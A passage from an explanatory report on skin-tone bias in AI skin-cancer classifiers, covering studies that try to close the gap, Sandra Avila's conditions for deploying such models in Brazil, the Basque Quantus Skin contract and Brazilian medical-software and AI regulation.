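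This research became Bissoto's doctoral thesis, *Robust Skin Lesion Analysis* (2024), advised by Avila and co-supervised by Valle. In the abstract, Bissoto reports that models that commonly passed 90% AUC on random splits reached only 58% on the trap sets. In a workshop talk five months after the defence, *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis* (2024), Bissoto still gave reliance on the background and poor generalisation as the reasons for developing a newer method, BiasPrune.

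### Attempts to close the skin-tone gap

None of these methods addresses the shortage of images of dark skin. Two projects from 2026, neither by Avila, try to compensate for it.

In *Investigação e aprimoramento de sistemas de diagnóstico auxiliado por computador* ("Investigation and improvement of computer-aided diagnosis systems"), Magesk, Bouzon and colleagues at the Federal University of Espírito Santo changed the loss function to give more weight to rare combinations of diagnosis and skin group, not just to rare diagnoses as an ordinary balanced loss does. An error on a dark-skin melanoma therefore counts far more than one on a common lesion on light skin. They used an extended version of PAD-UFES-20, which has 17,578 phone photographs of six kinds of lesion. Only 570 show skin types 4 to 6, and only 25 of those are melanomas.

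| Network | Balanced accuracy, types 1–3: before → after | Balanced accuracy, types 4–6: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71% → 66% | 64% → 61% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 70% → 65% | 64% → 70% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 70% → 63% | 60% → 61% |
| CAFormer-S18 | 72% → 69% | 63% → 67% |
| DaViT-tiny | 71% → 69% | 66% → 67% |
| MaxViT-tiny | 70% → 66% | 58% → 65% |
| MViTv2-small | 71% → 64% | 63% → 64% |

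The abstract reports a rise from 58% to 69% on dark skin in one network. The detailed results give 65% for that network, MaxViT-tiny, and the discussion also describes a gain of about seven points. All seven networks did worse on lighter skin, which accounts for much of the reduction in the gap between skin tones. ResNet-50 did worse on both groups, but its gap still shrank.

Magesk and colleagues call the two skin groups statistically equivalent after the change because the remaining differences were not significant. With so few images of dark skin, a real difference could easily go undetected. Balanced accuracy here is an average over six diagnoses, so it does not show how many melanomas the models missed. As published, the formula rescales the weights to an average of zero, which would make the weight of every light-skin group negative and reward errors on those groups. The models still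 worked, so the code presumably does something different.

Shabu, Ansari and Aslam (2026), in *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias*, instead made 808 artificial images with the image generator Stable Diffusion, which they adapted using 1,407 ISIC images that a program had classified as dark skin. After they added the artificial images to the data, a classifier's accuracy rose from 85.45% to 92.14%, but its AUC fell from 97.65% to 94.80%. The before and after scores come from different sets of images, and the second set included artificial ones, which may have been easier to classify.

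The classifier also had a different task from Avila's. It separated lesions of pigment cells from all others, so melanomas and harmless moles were in the same class. Shabu and colleagues gave no results by skin tone, and no dermatologist checked the images. Among the starting images, the program found 1,352 of skin type 6 and only 55 of type 5. This distribution is unlikely and could mean that the program mistook shadows or dark lesions for dark skin.

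Artificial images can also bring back the artefacts that Avila's group has tried to remove. Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, studied an older type of generator trained on ISIC images. Black frames appeared in 25% of the real malignant images they checked and in 37% to 38% of the generated ones. Large frames never appeared around generated benign lesions, which made frames a stronger cue for malignancy. Rulers and hair were rarer in the generated images. Adding 15,000 generated malignant images to the real ones made one classifier less sensitive to frames, with almost no loss of performance, but other ways of mixing real and generated images made classifiers more sensitive.

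## What does Avila ask for before such a model is used on Brazilian patients?

Avila wants developers to decide whom a model is for, test it on varied cases, publish its limits and withdraw it if it fails. She explained most of this to Carreira in 2021 while answering questions about AI in general, and she never presented her conditions as a checklist. She was not arguing against medical AI, which she expected to become as ordinary as electricity.

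### Her conditions

Avila first asks what problem a model solves and for whom. She complained that developers usually skip this question and offer their models as suitable for anything. "Our models should come with a medicine leaflet," she said, meaning the *bula*, the folded sheet in a Brazilian box of medicine. The model's leaflet would list what the model is for, what it is not for and where it is known to cause problems.

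To write such a sheet, developers first have to look for failures. Avila asked for random tests on cases as varied as possible, and for a diverse team to think of the questions. She gave the example, which she called silly, of an Instagram filter that changes hair colour. It worked beautifully on straight hair but badly on her curls, which anyone with curly hair would have noticed at once. Missed melanomas are harder to notice, and even a diverse team would need biopsied lesions from many patients to find them.

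She also wanted to be able to audit an answer by tracing how the model got from input to output, but admitted that the best techniques "are not ready for this". Applied strictly, this condition would rule out every deep network her group has trained. Auditors can still inspect the training data and test a model without following its internal steps, as her group did when it hid the lesions.

Avila preferred the term "augmented intelligence" for diagnosis, meaning that a person and a machine together give a better answer. She said in the interview quoted by F3 Notícias that the final decision "always has to be the doctor's".

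Her last condition was that a faulty system should be taken out of use while its makers improve it. "Take that thing out!" she told Carreira. Researchers could keep studying it, but not while it was being used to make decisions about people. She did not say how bad the results must be before a system is withdrawn, or who should decide.

### Ethics lessons and facial recognition

Avila called for courses in computing, mathematics, statistics and engineering to teach more ethics and less technique. In one of her own classes, she asked one group of students to define ethics and another to find a news report about ethics, or the lack of it, in AI. She said the students began to question their data and the problems they were solving, and their final project differed from the one they had planned. This is a teacher's account of one class, so it is weak evidence that such lessons produce better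 models. But the advice to leave out hands and feet illustrates her point, because someone who asked which patients get melanoma there could have spotted the mistake without knowing anything about network design.

Avila gave Carreira two reasons why facial recognition should not be in use. First, many systems work badly on black skin, and a system that cannot tell faces apart may match an innocent person to a wanted one. She said this person is a victim twice, because the police pick them out for their skin and then arrest them by mistake. Second, she said "we are automating racism", because the technology harms people who are already at a disadvantage.

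A more accurate system would resolve only the first objection, since police could still use it mainly against Black people. Skin-cancer models are different, because a model that worked well on dark skin would help the people it now leaves out. Her objection to using them too early is therefore about their errors, and better evidence could resolve it.

The Brazilian digital-rights coalition Direitos na Rede (2024) and its allies made an argument close to Avila's second one in their comments on a draft of the national AI bill. They objected to the draft's provisions on facial recognition in public security and argued that its risk categories ignored violations that marginalised groups had already suffered.

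### Why foreign results may not hold in Brazil

Avila expected foreign results not to carry over to Brazil because the patients and their lesions differ. In the 2022 census by IBGE, the national statistics office, 45.3% of Brazilians described themselves as *pardo* (mixed race), 43.5% as white and 10.2% as black. These categories do not translate into Fitzpatrick types, and people who call themselves *pardo* can have quite different skin. Still, this population is very different from the one in the ISIC Archive.

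Datasets collected in Brazil can also have few images of dark skin. Barros and colleagues used 457 images from PAD-UFES-20, a dataset from the state of Espírito Santo, in their skin-type analysis. Five showed type 5 skin and one showed type 6, together about 1.3% of the images.

A newer project collects images during ordinary consultations at a public university hospital in Pernambuco, in the north-east. *DermAI* (Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone app that checks each photograph for blur and poor exposure and prompts staff to retake it if necessary. Staff record the patient's Fitzpatrick type and hold the phone about 5 cm from the skin. They avoid drawing on the skin first, to keep ink marks out of the pictures. After two years the team had 3,401 images.

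The team trained several networks on PAD-UFES-20 or on its own images, then tested them on both collections and on DDI. The networks had to choose among six diagnoses. These are average accuracies:

| Training images | Tested on PAD-UFES-20 | Tested on DDI | Tested on DermAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-UFES-20 | 74.6% | 16.7% | 49.8% |
| DermAI | 71.8% | 41.5% | 80.4% |
| Filtered PAD-UFES-20 and DermAI | 85.1% | 57.0% | 85.1% |
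| PAD-UFES-20, DermAI and DDI | 79.7% | 77.8% | 79.6% |

The fall from 74.6% to 49.8% occurred between two Brazilian collections, so it cannot show that foreign data are the problem. It does support testing a model where people will use it, since even another Brazilian hospital may have different patients, phones and habits. Adding DDI images to the training raised accuracy on DDI by about 21 points and lowered it by five or six on the other two collections, although Bezerra and colleagues write that it "did not improve performance".

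The 80.4% may be too high. According to the paper, the 3,401 images show only 200 lesions, about 17 pictures of each, and the team does not say whether it kept all the pictures of a lesion on the same side of the split. A network could score well by recognising lesions it had already seen. The collection also has only 30 melanoma images, and the team gives no results by skin type, although the app records it.

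### A leaflet for an ISIC-trained model

Avila did not write a leaflet herself. The one below is for the kind of model that Barros and colleagues tested.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Supported use | Research on dermoscopic images similar to those in the ISIC Archive. |
| Clinical use | None supported. No clinic has tested the model on its patients. |
| Phone photographs | Do not use. The model missed most melanomas in three collections of clinical images. |
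| Dark skin | Do not use. The tests included too few melanomas to give a reliable sensitivity. |
| Palms, soles and nails | Do not use. The model missed about a third of melanomas there, and more in images from unfamiliar sources. |
| Other skin cancers | A low score does not rule them out. The tests left out carcinomas. |
| Precautions | Rulers, ink marks and dark corners may change the answer. |
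| Possible harms | A missed melanoma, or a needless biopsy after a false alarm. |

The entry on other cancers matters because a patient who hears that a lesion is "probably not melanoma" may assume it is harmless when it could be another cancer. Basal cell carcinoma is much more common than melanoma, and DermAI has 477 images of it.

A hospital team in Seville already gives a warning of this kind. Its dermatologists diagnose about 150 melanomas a year, only two or three of them acral. They removed the acral cases from their research model's training data because the model failed on them. José Juan Pereyra Rodríguez, one of the dermatologists, told the Spanish investigative outlet Civio in *Mole or cancer?* that his instruction is not to use the algorithm on acral lesions. The same exclusion made Avila cry, but the Seville team admits it openly. The warning should prevent some wrong diagnoses,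 but it doesn't help patients with acral melanoma. Pereyra Rodríguez estimated that gathering enough local cases would take about 50 years.

### What seven melanomas can show

The entry on dark skin is hard to improve because the test groups are so small. On DDI's darkest skin, the models that Barros and colleagues tested found on average two of seven melanomas. If a model's true sensitivity is *p*, the chance that it finds exactly *k* of seven is:

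P(*k*) = C(7, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(7 − *k*)

Here C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* melanomas from seven. The usual 95% interval excludes any value of *p* that would give a result at least this high, or at least this low, less than 2.5% of the time. For two out of seven, the interval runs from about 4% to 71%, so the model could be nearly useless on dark skin or about as good as some products on sale.

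Even if a model found all seven melanomas, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 59% to 100%, so it might still miss four in ten. To show a sensitivity above 90% by this standard, it would have to find 36 melanomas without missing any. At the rate of 0.9 cases per 100,000 that Morales-Forero and colleagues gave for darker-skinned people, it would take a population of 4 million to produce 36 cases in a year. No single hospital could run that test, so showing this for each skin type would take a national effort or many years.

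### The Basque purchase

In 2022 the Basque health service, Osakidetza, awarded a €1.6 million contract for medical-imaging algorithms to Transmural Biotech, a company owned by the insurer Asisa. The contract required at least 85% sensitivity and at least 85% specificity (the share of healthy cases the algorithm clears). One of the two algorithms Osakidetza chose was Quantus Skin, which estimates the risk that a lesion is malignant so hospitals can see the most urgent patients first.

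Civio reported in 2025 that a published study by Madrid dermatologists and optics researchers found a sensitivity of 69.1% (38 of 55 melanomas) and a specificity of 80.2% (142 of 177 healthy cases). Chance could explain the shortfall in specificity, but it is unlikely to explain the sensitivity, whose 95% interval is roughly 55% to 81%.

The company had trained Quantus Skin on about 56,000 ISIC images and then on images of 513 patients at a Madrid hospital, all of them white. The study did not test how skin colour affected the results. The Basque Country has more than 60,000 residents from the Maghreb and sub-Saharan Africa, but according to its public catalogue of algorithms, Quantus Skin needs no measures to promote equality. Asking Avila's question about the intended population would have exposed this problem before anyone signed the contract.

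David Fernández Rodríguez, the company's chief executive, blamed the results on photographs taken without following the instructions, and told Civio that reliability improved once the images were cropped properly. But the study's photographers were dermatologists who specialised in this work, and general practitioners are unlikely to do better. On skin colour he said, "What I am making available is a tool, with its limitations." Osakidetza replied that it was still testing the algorithm and would decide based on the results, but did not address the 85% requirement. If no patient's care depended on the algorithm during these tests, Osakidetza had not broken Avila's rule about studying a system outside clinical use.

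Fernández Rodríguez also pointed to a measure that makes Quantus Skin look better, negative predictive value, the share of "benign" answers that are right. If 1% of lesions were melanomas, Quantus Skin's error rates would give a value of 99.6%, compared with 99% for a program that called every lesion benign.

The study's researchers defended the balance between the two kinds of error, arguing that fewer false alarms would keep specialists' clinics from overcrowding. Josep Malvehy, who heads a skin-cancer unit in Barcelona, told Civio that he would demand a sensitivity of at least 92% to 94%. Avila's conditions do not include a minimum sensitivity.

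### The cost of waiting

Avila began her project for health posts that have no dermatologist. Waiting for a better model can harm patients there, because the alternative to a flawed one may be a nurse or general practitioner who misses even more.

Suppose that ten of the people who come to a clinic with a worrying lesion have melanoma. Staff alone would refer five of them, and the model alone would detect seven. If the clinic refers everyone whom either the staff or the model suspects, and their mistakes are independent, it misses 10 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.5 melanomas on average and catches 8.5. If it refers only the people whom both suspect, it catches 3.5, fewer than the five that staff would catch without the model. "Augmented intelligence" could mean either arrangement, even if the doctor makes the final decision.

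Under the first rule, even a model that found only 30% of melanomas on dark skin would raise the number caught from 5 to 6.5. This is a good argument against waiting for complete proof, but it depends on staff never taking a "benign" answer as reassurance. Helena Matute, a psychologist interviewed by Civio, warned that people tend to trust AI too much. At Quantus Skin's rate, there would also be about 200 false alarms, in a town that has no dermatologist to see those patients.

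A silent trial would avoid most of these risks. Patients would receive their usual care while the model scored their images in the background, and researchers would later compare the scores with biopsy results. This fits Avila's demand to study a system without deploying it, but no patient would benefit during the trial. The trial would also miss some cancers unless patients whom the staff had not suspected of having cancer were followed up too.

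### What Brazilian regulators require

Avila told Carreira that regulators would refuse to approve some applications because of bias, and that developers had better start fixing the problem before someone held them to account. By late 2026 Brazil had rules for medical software and a wider AI bill in Congress, but there was no clear sign that either required results broken down by skin type or race.

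Brazil's health regulator, Anvisa, treats diagnostic software as a medical device, whether or not it uses AI. Its *Resolução de Diretoria Colegiada (RDC) nº 657* (2022) deals specifically with such software, while *RDC nº 751* (2022) covers medical devices in general, including labels and instructions for use. In a presentation published by the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress, Anvisa explained that makers must prove safety and performance for the use they state. It also promised to revise RDC 657 and add new mechanisms for AI.

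These rules already require something like Avila's leaflet. The law firm Machado Meyer's overview, *Panorama Regulatório da Saúde Digital no Brasil* (2026), lists clinical validation, instructions for use and monitoring after sale among RDC 657's requirements. The list is partial, and it does not include results by skin type or race. Without such a requirement, a company could offer an average result from mostly white patients as its validation.

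The Senate passed the AI bill on 10 December 2024 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). Its version lists health among the areas where AI can be high-risk, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs*. In a presentation on the bill's original text, Favero (2023) counted five non-discrimination duties for riskier systems. But a general duty not to discriminate does not necessarily require a company to measure sensitivity on dark skin. The bill also exempts research and testing done before a system enters the market or service (quoted in Direitos na Rede, 2025), which would leave room for silent trials.

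The bill then stalled in the lower house. The rapporteur was still drafting his report in June 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026), and in July Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the elections. The house was still discussing the bill and 37 attached proposals on 1 October, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026), and no news of a vote had appeared by early December. A separate consumer bill comes closer to Avila's demand for audits because it would require human review of automated decisions and audits against algorithmic discrimination, but TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reported only its approval by one committee.

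Avila's prediction also assumes that companies wait for approval. In *Empresas driblam Anvisa e vendem software de IA para hospitais*, Ribeiro (2026) reported in November that some were selling AI software to Brazilian hospitals without approval. One of them, MPS Cloud, had applied in September to register a product called TurboMR and was selling it while Anvisa considered the application.
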